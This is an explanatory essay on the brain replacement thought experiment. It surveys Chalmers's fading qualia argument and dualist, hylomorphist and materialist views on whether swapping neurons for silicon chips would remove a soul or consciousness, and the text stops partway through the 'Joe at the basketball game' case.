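# Would replacing a brain with silicon, neuron by neuron, remove the soul?

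## What is the brain replacement thought experiment, and what does it claim about the soul?

In the brain replacement thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the neurons of a living human brain with artificial parts, a few at a time, until no neurons remain. Each part does the same work as the neuron it replaces, so the patient talks, remembers and plays chess exactly as before. Philosophers have argued over versions of this scenario since about 1980, mostly to settle whether a mind depends on what the brain is made of or only on how its parts work together.

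The thought experiment doesn't mention souls or imply that the patient loses one, but many people who hear of it think that whatever is left at the end would have no soul. They then have to explain when the soul went, since the patient seems unchanged at every step. They could say it went when less than half of the brain was biological, but it is hard to say why half should matter more than a third.

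### The procedure

The philosopher Chalmers (1995) describes the procedure step by step in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He starts with himself and a system he calls Robot, which has silicon chips in place of neurons. The chips affect one another in the same pattern as his neurons do. He then imagines a long series of brains between the two, each only slightly different from its neighbour.

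In the first of these brains, a chip replaces a single neuron. The surrounding living cells still communicate by electrical pulses and chemicals, which a chip cannot use directly, so Chalmers equips the chip with tiny transducers, devices that convert one kind of signal into another. They convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and other devices convert the result into the electrical and chemical output that the neighbouring cells would have received from the neuron.

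In the next brain, chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons. The chips could still communicate chemically, but this isn't necessary, so Chalmers replaces the converters between them with an ordinary digital link. This is a bigger change than it looks, because replacing one neuron left all the chemistry between cells in place, while the digital link ends the chemical signalling between that pair.

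From here on, the groups of chips grow. Inside a group there is no biochemistry, and converters remain only at its edge, where silicon meets living tissue. In the last brain of the series, no neurons remain and no biochemical mechanism is essential to how it works. Chalmers adds that if glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, contribute to the processing, chips replace them too. The rest of the body remains human, and throughout the series the brain receives signals from the senses and moves the muscles.

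Chalmers puts the number of neurons in the brain at about 10^11, or a hundred billion. Replacing one per second would take more than three thousand years, but the pace doesn't matter, and a surgeon could replace a million at a time. The scenario requires a series of brains in which neighbours differ very little and the first and last are made of completely different materials.

The thought experiment also stipulates that each chip exactly matches the local behaviour of its neuron. The patient's unchanged behaviour follows from this stipulation; nobody has observed it in a real patient. Whether any real device could match a neuron exactly is a separate question, partly for neuroscience.

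Strictly, Chalmers describes a row of different brains, and nobody in the row has to undergo replacement. To speak of a soul being removed, we have to read the row as successive stages in one patient's life. That reading is natural enough, but it adds the question of whether the patient at the end is still the same person.

### Where the scenario came from

The thought experiment grew out of a dispute about whether computers can understand. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never by itself give a machine understanding, because brains have causal powers that programs lack. In one of the published replies, *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, Pylyshyn (1980) described a consequence of this view that he found astonishing. Suppose that integrated circuits gradually replaced the cells in someone's brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced.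 If Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would in all likelihood keep speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by the sounds that listeners took for words.

In this early version, words and thoughts lose their meaning and are no longer about anything. It does not address experiences such as pain or colour. Pylyshyn also asked a question that recurs in later discussions. If the right kind of stuff matters, is it groups of cells, single neurons, proteins, or atoms of carbon and hydrogen?

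Steven Savitt (1982) and T. Cuda (1985) discussed similar cases, and Chalmers lists both among his predecessors. The title of Cuda's paper, *Against Neural Chauvinism*, gives a fair idea of his position.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the idea as a surgical operation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon that opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments measure the top layer of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that models it and runs the program on a computer beside the table. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the living layer with the simulation's output. The patient can press and release the button repeatedly and should feel no difference. Once the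 patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and a new artificial one takes over.

Moravec's operation differs from Chalmers's series in ways that matter for any talk of proportions. The patient's skull holds a shrinking living brain, connected by cable to a computer. No chips enter the skull, so it never holds a half-silicon brain. The patient also loses the original body, which Chalmers leaves alone. Moravec had a different purpose too, which was to let people keep up with machines that would otherwise outpace them. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he writes that readers are welcome to treat such proposals as thought experiments, but that he regards them as real and highly desirable possibilities.

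Searle returned to the subject in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and described several possible outcomes of the replacement. In one, the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while their voice keeps giving normal answers. Chalmers's paper followed three years later, partly as a reply.

### The terms of the debate

Here, a creature is conscious, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that creature. For example, there is something it is like to bite into a lemon. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence or the ability to speak. A dog in pain is conscious, but a pocket calculator, as far as anyone can tell, is not.

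Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the sourness of a lemon or the way red looks. Two people who agree on which tomatoes are ripe can still wonder whether red looks the same to both of them, which is a question about qualia.

The functional organization of a system is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, its inputs and its outputs, regardless of what the parts are made of. According to Chalmers, one specifies it by giving the number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and on inputs. For example, a staircase light may have two switches, each either up or down, and a lamp that shines exactly when the switches are in different positions. Copper wiring can realize that pattern, and so can plumbing with two valves and a water wheel that turns only when the valves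 are in different positions.

The same object has many such patterns, depending on how finely one divides it. Describing the brain as just two hemispheres, for example, would leave out nearly everything of interest. Chalmers therefore requires a description fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, though a coarser level might also be.

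A functional isomorph of a system has the same functional organization at that level of detail and is in the corresponding state. The wired staircase and the plumbed one are isomorphs only while their switches and valves are in matching positions. Chalmers requires matching states because a sleeping twin, for example, might share his brain's organization but not his experiences. Every brain in the replacement series is, by construction, a functional isomorph of the first.

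Chalmers uses the series of replacements to support a principle he calls organizational invariance. It says that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has the same experiences, including how red looks. If the principle is true, the final silicon brain has the same experiences the living one did. Opponents hold that a system could have the same organization without any experience, a supposed condition usually called absent qualia.

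Something can be conceivable without being empirically possible. A person can conceive of a brick that hangs in mid-air when released. The description contains no contradiction, but the laws of nature rule that out. Most people can likewise conceive of a silicon isomorph without experience. Chalmers grants that this is intelligible but denies that it settles anything about the actual world. He points out that a world without relativity is also intelligible, and that this does not falsify Einstein's theory. He claims only that, given the laws that actually hold, isomorphs without experience are very unlikely.

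Practical feasibility is a separate question. Human surgeons might never be able to operate on a hundred billion neurons, even if doing so would break no law of nature.

### What might be lost

People mean at least three different things when they say that the replaced brain would have no soul.

Some people who speak of removing the soul mean that an immaterial thing has departed. This is a form of substance dualism, the view that a person is, or has, an immaterial soul distinct from the body. Plato and Descartes are its best-known defenders. On this view, the soul is not part of the brain, so a brain scan would not find it. Losing the soul would mean that it left the body, or perhaps stopped acting through it.

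Others mean that the body has lost its living form. In hylomorphism, the view of Aristotle and Aquinas, the soul is the form that makes a body a living body of its kind. Aristotle writes in *De Anima* that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul. Plants have souls in this sense, even though they are not assumed to feel or think. On this view, saying the patient has lost their soul means that a body with a silicon brain would no longer be a living human body, however well it imitated one.

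A third group uses "soul" without any religious or Aristotelian theory behind it. When they say the soul has gone, they mean either that consciousness has gone or that whatever made the patient that particular person has gone. Either can be lost without the other. If a stranger with other memories woke up in the patient's bed, someone would be conscious, but it would not be the patient. Most people would say that a patient under deep anaesthesia is still there but temporarily has no experience. Chalmers's paper is only about experience and contains no argument about immaterial souls or about what makes a body alive.

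Whatever the soul is, saying that the replacement removes it implies that the patient had a soul at the start, that whatever exists at the end has none, and that the soul was lost during the procedure. The loss could be gradual.

The claim that a factory-made silicon brain would have no soul is weaker than the claim that replacement removes the soul, because it doesn't involve a loss. The replacement series connects the two claims, since its last brain is essentially a copy of Robot and could match the factory-made brain chip for chip. Somebody who thinks that people have souls and that the factory-made brain has none must therefore explain what happens to the soul in the series. They may say that it is lost somewhere along the way, or that origins matter and a brain that began as living tissue keeps something its factory-made double never had.

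### What could happen along the way

The available answers are these:

- Nothing is lost. The last figure in the series has whatever the first one had. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, attributes this view of experience to Moravec, and a similar one to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.
- The loss is sudden. Somewhere in the series there is a brain with the soul, or with full experience, and the very next brain has none. Chalmers's name for this, in the case of experience, is suddenly disappearing qualia.
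- The loss is gradual. Brains in the middle of the series have less than the first and more than the last. Özkural places Searle here.
- For some stretch there is no fact of the matter. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time passes through a period when he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting his hairs would not settle it. On this answer the middle brains are borderline cases of the same kind. It differs from gradual loss, on which a middle brain definitely has a reduced amount.
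- There was never a soul to lose. The patient did not have one before the operation either, so the question of when it left has a false premise.

Özkural's own view does not fit neatly under any of these. He thinks that a brain simulated on a digital computer would probably have experience, with much the same structure as the original brain's. But he expects this experience to have a different "texture", because the physical material has changed.

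A person can give different answers for different senses of "soul". A materialist can say that there was never an immaterial soul to lose, but that experience would still fade as chips replaced the neurons. A dualist can say that the soul left when one particular neuron was replaced, though no one, perhaps not even the patient, could have told which.

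## If there is a soul, could replacing neurons remove it?

Whether replacing neurons could remove a soul depends on what a soul is and what it does to the brain. Substance dualists such as Descartes hold that the immaterial soul is what thinks and feels, and most add that it moves the body. One of Descartes's arguments for dualism, in his *Meditations* (1641), bears directly on gradual replacement. He wrote that every body has parts, but that he could find none in himself as a thinking thing. Losing a foot or an arm, he held, would take nothing away from his mind.

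### An indivisible soul

Swinburne, the best-known recent defender of substance dualism, holds much the same view. In *Dualism Intact* (1996), he suggests that because souls take up no space, we may suppose that they are indivisible.

If a soul is indivisible, a patient with a half-silicon brain has either a whole soul or none. But the number of neurons the soul acts through could still shrink gradually. It might act through a million neurons early in the operation and a thousand near the end while remaining whole, just as a paralysed person commands fewer muscles but is no less a person.

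Swinburne's main argument that we have such souls is a reworking of one from Descartes. It has three premises, which he set in 1984:

1. I am a conscious person and I exist in 1984.
2. Suppose that my body perishes in the last instant of 1984. Whatever else is true of 1984, so long as it is compatible with that and with my being conscious, it is logically possible that I exist in 1985.
3. It is not logically possible that I exist in 1985, after my body has perished, unless I had a soul in 1984.

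If "I have no soul" were compatible with the description of 1984, premise 2 would make survival without a soul possible, which premise 3 rules out. So a conscious person whose body is about to perish must have a soul. Whether the body then perishes can hardly affect whether the person had a soul beforehand, so every conscious person has one.

Alston and Smythe replied by adding "I am purely material" to the description instead. If that is compatible with being conscious, premise 2 is false. Swinburne answers that it isn't, but he admits that his argument won't persuade anyone who is more certain that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true. This concedes a lot, because someone who doesn't know whether people are purely material has no obvious way to tell whether premise 2 holds.

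Neurology also raises a difficulty for the view that souls are indivisible. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Brown's master's thesis *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (2024) describes an idealised version of one test on such patients. A blindfolded patient holds a pipe in the left hand and a pen in the right. Afterwards each hand can pick out a related object, a lighter for the pipe and a pencil for the pen. But the patient cannot say whether objects in different hands are of the same kind, although this is easy when one hand holds both.

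Brown thinks this looks like two streams of experience in one head, which a single undivided soul should not have. The philosophers Hershenov and Taylor reply on the dualist's behalf that one soul has both streams but can compare them only through connections in the brain. Brown finds this contrived, because it is unclear why an immaterial mind would need nerve fibres to compare its own thoughts. The reply is awkward, but the patients behave like one person in daily life, so the evidence falls well short of showing that souls divide.

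### The interaction dilemma

Suppose the patient has an indivisible soul that acts on the brain. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Cutter (2025) writes that dualists usually take the union of soul and body to involve the body affecting the soul, as when the state of someone's sensory systems gives them an experience. Many dualists add that the soul affects the body, as when someone's intention to raise a hand makes the hand go up. For that to happen, the soul must make some neuron fire when its physical inputs alone would not have made it fire, or keep it from firing when they would have.

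Imagine that the soul acts on the body by making a neuron fire, and a surgeon replaces that neuron with a chip. If the soul can make the chip fire in the same way, it is still attached there, and the replacement hasn't removed it. If it can't, the chip won't fire at times when the neuron would have. After enough such replacements, the patient will decide to raise a hand and the hand will stay down. That change in behaviour would mean the chips weren't equivalent to the neurons, which contradicts the thought experiment's premise that they are.

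This argument has a gap, because a chip might fire at exactly the moments when the soul would have made the neuron fire, without the soul being involved. To build such a chip, the designer would have to predict what the soul would do. If the soul's decisions follow from the state of the brain by a regular law, a good enough set of chips could compute those decisions as well as replace the neurons, and the soul could leave without any change in behavior. But many dualists believe that souls choose freely, in ways that nothing beforehand determines. In that case no chip could compute the choices, and the chips might produce plausible behavior but could match the original only by luck.

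A dualist who believes in a soul that acts on the brain has good reason to reject the scenario. Chalmers assumes that the parts of a brain follow fixed rules, which chips can follow too. If a soul intervenes, the neurons do not follow such rules by themselves, and chips that do will not reproduce the patient's behaviour. Evidence could bear on this view. Surgeons might one day build chips that match neurons perfectly in a laboratory dish, and the dualist should expect patients who receive enough of them to lose the power to act on their decisions. Brown, a physicalist, remarks that to his knowledge nobody has ever shown that a physical effect lacked a sufficient physical cause.

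Suppose instead that the brain gives the soul its experiences but the soul does not act on the brain. The soul could then leave with the first neuron or the last without changing the patient's speech, which the brain produces unaided. If a doctor asked whether anything had changed, the patient would say no whether or not the soul had left. No observation could therefore show whether the soul leaves when 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the neurons have been replaced. On this view, souls also play no part in causing anything people say about souls, including dualists' own arguments.

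Even if the soul acts on the body, that gives little reason to think it would be lost at a particular percentage of neurons replaced. Descartes thought the soul acted through the pineal gland, a pea-sized structure near the centre of the brain. Nobody believes this now, but if the link did run through one small region, a surgeon could replace most of the brain without affecting the link, or break it by replacing a tiny fraction of one per cent.

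### God, laws of nature and living tissue

Many dualists will say that what the chips do is irrelevant, because souls accompany only living tissue. God may have arranged this, or it may be a law of nature.

Cutter agrees that ensoulment, his word for a soul's joining a body, presumably follows some regularity. Dualists already assume this when they expect the next human baby to have a soul. It holds even if God creates each soul individually, as long as God reliably does so when a body meets the right condition. What that condition is remains open, but Cutter suggests that a functional organization suitably like a human being's is enough, a view he calls functional sufficiency. He compares it with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, which proposes the same kind of lawful guarantee for experience.

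He supports the suggestion with a story about aliens. They have languages, governments and art, and their nervous systems process information in ways that loosely resemble ours, but they are made of green goo that contains no carbon. If we have souls, he thinks it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that they do too. Souls might require a carbon-based body, but it isn't obvious why they would. He then argues that a machine organized like a human brain is in much the same position as the aliens, and that a perfect functional isomorph of a human has an even better claim to a soul than they do, because it resembles us more closely in the ways that matter. He would put the chance that such machines would have souls, given that we do, at more than about a quarter, though he doesn't think it should be high.

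Alan Turing answered a theological version of the living-tissue view in 1950, in the article that introduced his test for machine intelligence. On this view, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit. He added that people who built thinking machines would be no more guilty of usurping God's power to create souls than parents are. In both cases, they would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates" (quoted in Cutter).

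Turing's argument is a good answer to anyone who says that God could not put a soul in silicon, but it doesn't answer a believer who says that God would not. That view is harder to defend when the neurons are replaced gradually, because God would have to take a soul away from a patient who already has one and is in the middle of a conversation, rather than leave a new machine without one.

Appealing to a law doesn't avoid the interaction dilemma either. Suppose a law detaches the soul when the living part of the brain falls below some level. If the soul was moving the body, the patient will stop acting on purpose at that level, and everyone will be able to see where it is. If the patient carries on as before, the soul wasn't doing anything that the chips couldn't do without it. God could keep the body talking after the soul had gone, but that hypothesis fits anything we could observe.

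In the Irish Times interview *How do you know you actually exist?*, Swinburne says it is plausible that a law of nature makes each human foetus give rise to a soul at a certain stage of its development. He also says we would have grounds for thinking robots conscious only if the events inside them that cause their behaviour resembled the brain events that cause ours. He thinks silicon chips that interact electronically are too different from carbon-based cells that exchange chemicals, so we are not justified in believing that robots are conscious. He concludes that they are not persons.

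His reason doesn't fully support his conclusion, because having no grounds to think that something is conscious is different from having grounds to think that it isn't. The reason also applies less well to the replacement patient than to a robot. A robot has no history of consciousness, but everyone agrees that the patient was conscious before the operation. The patient's inner workings then become less like ours one neuron at a time. Perhaps our confidence that the patient is conscious should decline with each replacement, but that would be a gradual change in our evidence, and Swinburne thinks the soul cannot be lost gradually.

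### A soul that stays, sleeps or leaves unnoticed

Swinburne does not think that losing one's original neurons is enough to lose one's soul. Dew (2014), in *Swinburne’s New Soul*, quotes a case in which surgeons replace a different tenth of someone's brain each year for ten years, using tissue from clones, and the patient stays conscious during every operation. Swinburne thinks it at least logically possible that the same person is there at the end. Dew believes in souls himself, but he objects that the case is no evidence for them. Our bodies constantly replace their matter through metabolism, and if a purely physical organism can be conscious, it could presumably stay conscious through the surgery too.

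The new tissue in that case is alive. But Swinburne (2009) makes a more general claim in *Substance Dualism*. He says he has survived any operation, whatever happens to his physical parts, as long as he goes on having thoughts, feelings and purposes. By that standard, a patient whose experience continued with a silicon brain would keep their soul, so the question becomes whether experience would continue.

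Rabbi Michael Abraham, who has a background in physics, also starts from the view that the soul stays. In *On Artificial Intelligence*, an exchange on his website, a reader, Jonathan Lazerson, asks when the feeling of understanding would disappear if artificial neurons replaced someone's real ones one by one. Abraham says he has no idea, and adds that as long as there is a soul in the body, replacing a neuron is no different from replacing any other organ. He argues that neurons alone can't be what matters, because a dead person has all the same neurons and feels nothing. That example is weaker than he suggests, because a dead person's neurons have stopped firing, while the artificial neurons would still be working.

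Lazerson asks Abraham why, if replacing neurons can produce an all-artificial brain, one couldn't build such a brain from scratch. Abraham answers that this doesn't follow. Surgeons can replace a living person's organs one at a time, but that doesn't mean they could assemble a living person out of organs. He doesn't know whether a soul would enter a brain built neuron by neuron, or whether it would do so at the third neuron or the millionth. He later says he was allowing only for artificial neurons that are themselves biological, and he calls it delusional to think that a soul would enter a machine of iron, however sophisticated.

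The restriction brings back the original problem, because a soul that would never enter a metal brain might still stay in a patient whose brain became metal bit by bit. If Abraham says it would stay, then nothing is lost in the operation. If he says instead that metal drives the soul out, he has to explain how much metal that takes, and he has already said that he doesn't know at which neuron a soul would arrive.

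Brown thinks that dualists who say the soul stays with the silicon brain must accept some strange consequences. If someone cut the brain's power and restored it centuries later, the soul would have either waited in limbo or left and come back. If someone reset the chips to copy a second person's neurons and then reset them again, Brown imagines "dancing souls" that detach from the same object and reattach to it. A dualist can compare the first case to reviving a patient whose heart has stopped. The comparison seems fair for a few minutes without power, and it isn't clear why a longer wait would make a difference if the soul is immaterial. The second case is harder because the dualist has to say whose soul is present at each reset, and nothing observable would show whose it is.

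Another possibility is that the soul stays but stops having experiences. Swinburne allows that, under the current laws of nature, souls may function only when connected to a working brain. Somebody who thinks that only living brains count could say that the patient's soul is still there at the end, as it is in dreamless sleep. However, a soul in dreamless sleep isn't deciding anything, so if souls normally move bodies, the patient's body should lie still. If souls don't move bodies, the soul's sleep would be as hard to detect as its departure. This is also a different claim, because the operation now removes experience but not the soul.

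Finally, a dualist can say that replacing one particular neuron would remove the soul, but that we will never know which one. Swinburne comes close to this view. He considers the objection that if being a particular person is all-or-nothing, then replacing one last neuron could end that person's existence. "True, but so what?" he replies, adding that we know from quantum theory and chaos theory that very small causes can have very large effects. He attributes our inability to find out whether someone has survived to the fact that humans aren't omniscient.

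The position is consistent, and some philosophers hold that every apparently blurred boundary is sharp and unknowable in the same way. But the comparison with chaos theory is limited, because we can see the storm that grows from a small disturbance, while a patient who lost the soul and kept chatting would show no visible change. Swinburne is also writing about neurons taken from elsewhere, presumably other living brains. A patient who received only human cells would run the same risk, so this cut-off has no special connection with silicon. And if nobody can know where the boundary lies, there is no reason to put it at half.

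### The soul as the form of the body

The interaction dilemma doesn't apply in the same way to the soul as Aristotle and Aquinas understand it, because they consider the soul the form of the living body, not a separate thing that acts on neurons. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that the whole soul is in each part of the body. The soul makes each part the living part it is, so a dead eye is an eye only in name, like an eye in a painting. He adds that not all of the soul's powers are in every part, since sight is in the eye and not in the foot.

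It follows that no neuron contains a piece of soul for the surgeon to take out. Removing two fifths of someone's neurons would not remove two fifths of their soul, just as someone who has lost both legs still has their whole soul. For a hylomorphist, the interesting question is whether the silicon neurons would become part of the living body. When someone eats bread, it turns into living flesh and comes under the form of the body, but a wooden leg never becomes part of the living body, however useful it is.

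Moreland (2022), in *The modal argument and Bailey's contingent physicalism*, gives a hylomorphist's reasons for treating the chip as a prosthesis, although he is discussing a different replacement. He distinguishes separable parts, which could exist without belonging to the whole, from inseparable parts, which could not. The parts of a car engine are separable. They push on one another, and we describe them as having functions because a designer arranged them for a purpose. On Moreland's view, a living organism has only inseparable parts, whose roles in the whole belong to what they are. An object that somebody inserts and instructs merely behaves as if it had such a role. A silicon chip seems to be such an object, since it existed before it was put in the brain and could be taken out again. If so, each replacement would leave the patient, still a living thing, with less brain and a larger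 prosthesis.

But the carbon atoms in bread also existed before anyone ate them. The hylomorphist has to say that these atoms change in kind when a living body takes them up, and that the chip does not. This view has some support, because a body feeds its neurons and repairs them to some extent, and it would do neither for a chip. If the difference is supposed to go beyond feeding and repair, it is hard to see what evidence could support it, since the chip and the neuron perform the same function.

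Even if the chips are only tools, it doesn't follow that the soul has gone, because in Chalmers's version the rest of the body remains human. The heart beats, wounds heal, and blood cells form in the marrow. Dew quotes the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker on a more thorough case, in which nonorganic parts replace a person's organs until no metabolism or digestion is left. Baker says that the person would persist if higher brain function and the sense of self continued, but the organism would not. Chalmers's patient is nearly the reverse, because only the brain has been replaced and the rest of the organism is still alive.

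A hylomorphist could say that this patient still has a whole human soul but has lost the organ it needs for sensing and imagining. Aquinas thought that the intellect has no organ of its own but cannot think in this life without images, which do need an organ. The soul would then be present but unable to think, while the chips produced conversation. Or a hylomorphist could say that a body that only a machine holds together is no longer one organism, so the human being has died. Both answers depend on whether the body is alive as a whole, which doctors can investigate, and not on how much of the brain is silicon.

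Religious thinkers have looked for a similar threshold at the beginning of life. Aristotle put the first movements of a male foetus at about 40 days and those of a female at about 90, and medieval writers commonly treated these as the dates when the human soul arrives. Aquinas held that an embryo has first a nutritive soul like a plant's, then a sensitive soul like an animal's, and that God creates the rational soul at the end of the process. Many Muslim jurists, following a saying of Muhammad, put ensoulment at 120 days. Swinburne's law about foetuses does not specify the stage.

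These dates disagree, and no test could have settled which was right, but there was reasoning behind them. Followers of Aristotle reasoned that a form needs suitable matter, so a human soul could not be present until the body had the organs to exercise the soul's powers. They were looking for organization, and no one proposed that a foetus gained its soul at a certain weight. By the same reasoning, a brain that keeps its organization while its neurons are replaced might keep its soul. This would not follow if suitable matter has to be living matter, but a hylomorphist would then still have to say how much living matter is enough.

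### Anima and the angels

*You could be immaterial (or not)* (Bailey, 2023) describes another replacement case, involving an amoeba called Anima. God annihilates one of her atoms and puts the angel Gabriel in its place, with instructions to push and pull wherever the atom would have and to exert the same gravity. Anima squirms exactly as before. Over many months God does the same with every other atom, until she consists entirely of angels. Angels are immaterial, so a wholly material being has become a wholly immaterial one.

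Bailey lists four assumptions behind the story:

1. Immaterial things can interact with the material world.
2. Whatever takes over an atom's causal role in an organism becomes part of that organism.
3. Something composed entirely, at some very low level, of immaterial thinking beings is itself wholly immaterial.
4. A thing can survive the replacement of a part by something that does exactly the same work, and some things can survive the gradual replacement of all their parts.

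He doesn't regard these as certain, but he notes that many dualists already accept the first, since they think souls move bodies. Hylomorphists dispute the second. If the second is true, a silicon neuron becomes part of the patient, and so would a wooden leg if it were integrated closely enough.

Unlike the replacement patient, Anima crosses two exact boundaries. She stops being wholly material when Gabriel arrives, and she becomes wholly immaterial when she loses her last atom. Both boundaries follow from the meaning of "wholly", and there is no similar boundary when angels have replaced half of her atoms.

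Bailey challenges the idea that a material thing could not exist without being material. Dualists have used this idea to argue that since I could exist without being material, I am not a material thing now. Materialists have used it to argue that since I could exist as a wholly material being, I am one. If Anima's transformation is possible, both arguments fail. Bailey quotes Swinburne, who says that if he consists of nothing but matter and the matter perishes, it is not even logically possible for him to continue to exist. In Bailey's story, Anima starts as nothing but matter and still exists after all of it has perished.

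In the reverse case, an Anima made of angels could have them replaced by atoms until she was wholly material. Bailey therefore thinks that dualists should not say we must be immaterial, even if we are, and that materialists should not say we must be material.

Moreland discusses an earlier version of the story, in which the subject is a living human whom he calls Bradley. Among other objections, he says that the case treats organisms as mere collections of separable parts, which many dualists and hylomorphists deny. He argues that a mere collection cannot survive a change of members, however slow, so the story describes a succession of different Bradleys. Bailey answers that his argument doesn't require organisms to be mere collections, since God could make angels that could exist only as parts of Anima. He adds that if nothing could survive a change of parts, a person's body would cease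 to exist whenever they had a haircut.

Moreland's most serious objection is that the first Bradley and the last have nothing in common. When a black dog turns grey, the same dog is there throughout. He finds nothing that is there throughout in Bradley's case, where every part and every relation between parts is eventually gone. Bailey agrees that Anima could not survive the replacement of all her parts at once, but he thinks it is enough that each stage shares nearly all its parts with the next. He compares this to a bloody knife that passes through many officers' hands between the crime scene and the courtroom, and can still be used as evidence if the chain of custody is unbroken. He says that Anima herself is what stays the same throughout, and that a thing's being itself needs no further explanation.

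The chain shows that the story satisfies one reasonable rule about survival, but not that satisfying the rule is enough. A reader who began with Moreland's doubts will probably still have them. Bailey calls his judgements tentative and recommends that people who can't decide whether the transformation is possible hold theories of human nature that don't depend on it.

Bailey had earlier defended the principle that no conscious being can have another conscious being as a part. He concedes that the version of the story with Bradley breaks this principle, because Bradley and the angels are all conscious, so he uses an amoeba, which has no thoughts, instead. The amoeba is enough for his purpose because the idea he is attacking concerns all material things. It is less useful for settling whether a conscious person could go through the same change. To use the story for that, he would have to give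 up the principle, as he says other materialists may prefer to do.

Moreland also objects that nobody has ever thought a thing could move from one basic category of being to another. Bailey replies that they both believe in an almighty God, and so should be less sure which transformations are impossible.

If the reversed story is possible, someone might be immaterial at the start of a replacement and material at the end without a soul or anything else having left at any point. But the reversed Anima begins with many angelic parts for God to replace. The soul that Descartes and Swinburne describe has no parts, so it could not be replaced piece by piece.

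## What would experience be like halfway through? The fading qualia argument

People who use "soul" to mean consciousness need to explain what happens to the patient's experience, but they don't need to decide whether souls have parts. The hardest stage to describe is the middle, when half of the neurons have been replaced and the patient is still chatting with the surgeon. Chalmers (1995) used this difficulty to argue that experience would not fade at all, and he repeated the argument with small changes in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) calls it perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, although he offers a way to resist it.

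Chalmers assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and tries to derive something incredible from it:

1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow a silicon functional isomorph of Chalmers that has no experience. This is Robot.
2. Then there could be a series of brains running from Chalmers to Robot, in which neighbours differ very little and every brain is a functional isomorph of his.
3. Somewhere along the series, either full experience gives way to none in a single step, or experience dims before it disappears.
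4. It is very unlikely that full experience disappears in a single step.
5. If experience dimmed, some brains in the middle would belong to rational, conscious people who were wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing. That is very unlikely too.
6. So it is very unlikely that Robot has no experience.

Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument. He allows that experience might fade gradually, and he objects to the middle cases for other reasons. Mogensen thinks the list of options is incomplete, because it might be indeterminate whether the brains in the middle cases have experience.

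### Losing everything at once

Suppose that replacing the fifty-billionth neuron with a chip takes the patient from watching a basketball game in full colour to experiencing nothing. A surgeon who could switch between the neuron and the chip could then turn the patient's whole experience on and off. If the surgeon instead replaced the neuron bit by bit, a few molecules would make the difference between full experience and none. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of jump in the laws of nature that we find nowhere else.

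He also objects that any particular point would be arbitrary. "50 percent neural? 25 percent?" he asks, and a threshold at half of the brain's biological mass is open to the same objection. But the objection depends on our ignorance, because a theory of consciousness might one day explain why experience needs a certain amount of living tissue.

Swinburne's remark that very small causes can have very large effects seems to explain how experience could jump, but Chalmers argues that in such cases the large effect still varies continuously with the small cause, so it can take every value in between. A storm, for example, can have any strength from a breeze to a hurricane. If experience worked like that, some brains in the series would have an intermediate amount of it, so it would dim rather than jump. Chalmers adds that all known fundamental laws are continuous in this way, and that continuous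 laws cannot combine to produce a discontinuity.

In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides offers two counterexamples. If someone cuts through a rope one fibre at a time, the vase hanging from it will at some point fall and smash. And in the photoelectric effect, light can free an electron from a metal only if its frequency is above a certain threshold, although frequency varies continuously. The rope is the weaker example, because a slow-motion film would show the last fibres stretching and the vase gathering speed from rest. The electron either leaves the metal or doesn't, but just above the threshold it leaves with almost no energy left over. The equivalent for the patient would be a very faint experience that was either there or not, and Chalmers can allow that. He finds it incredible that a vivid experience of a basketball game could vanish in a single step.

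The idea that experience could blink on and off is less absurd than it sounds. Mogensen points out that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, we would expect the gaps to go unnoticed, because nobody is there to notice them. This makes an unnoticed blink easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why replacing one neuron should cause it.

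Someone who believes in an indivisible soul can accept the jump more easily, since a thing without parts can't leave gradually. Chalmers's survey of known laws covers physical quantities, and there is no obvious reason for souls to follow the same pattern. Anyone who thinks experience depends on the brain's physical make-up has more reason to worry about the jump, and will probably say instead that experience dims.

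### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers imagines himself as the first person in the series. He is at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, with the smell of junk food in the air and perhaps a throbbing headache. The players wear bright red and yellow uniforms. Someone he calls Joe, who is halfway along the series, is at the same game.

If experience dims along the way, Joe's is much poorer than Chalmers's. He might experience faded pink where Chalmers experiences bright red, and several shades that Chalmers can tell apart might look the same to him. The roar of a crowd might be a distant rumble to him, and a headache only the mildest twinge. Experience may also fade in other ways, including some we can't imagine, but Chalmers thinks the brightness and the fine distinctions must go before the end. If they all lasted until the final moment and then disappeared together, the loss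 would be sudden again.

But Joe is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, so he says what Chalmers says. He exclaims about the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise, though he barely hears it. If what someone judges depends on how their brain functions, Joe sincerely judges that he is seeing bright red, and will keep judging so however carefully he attends to the colour.

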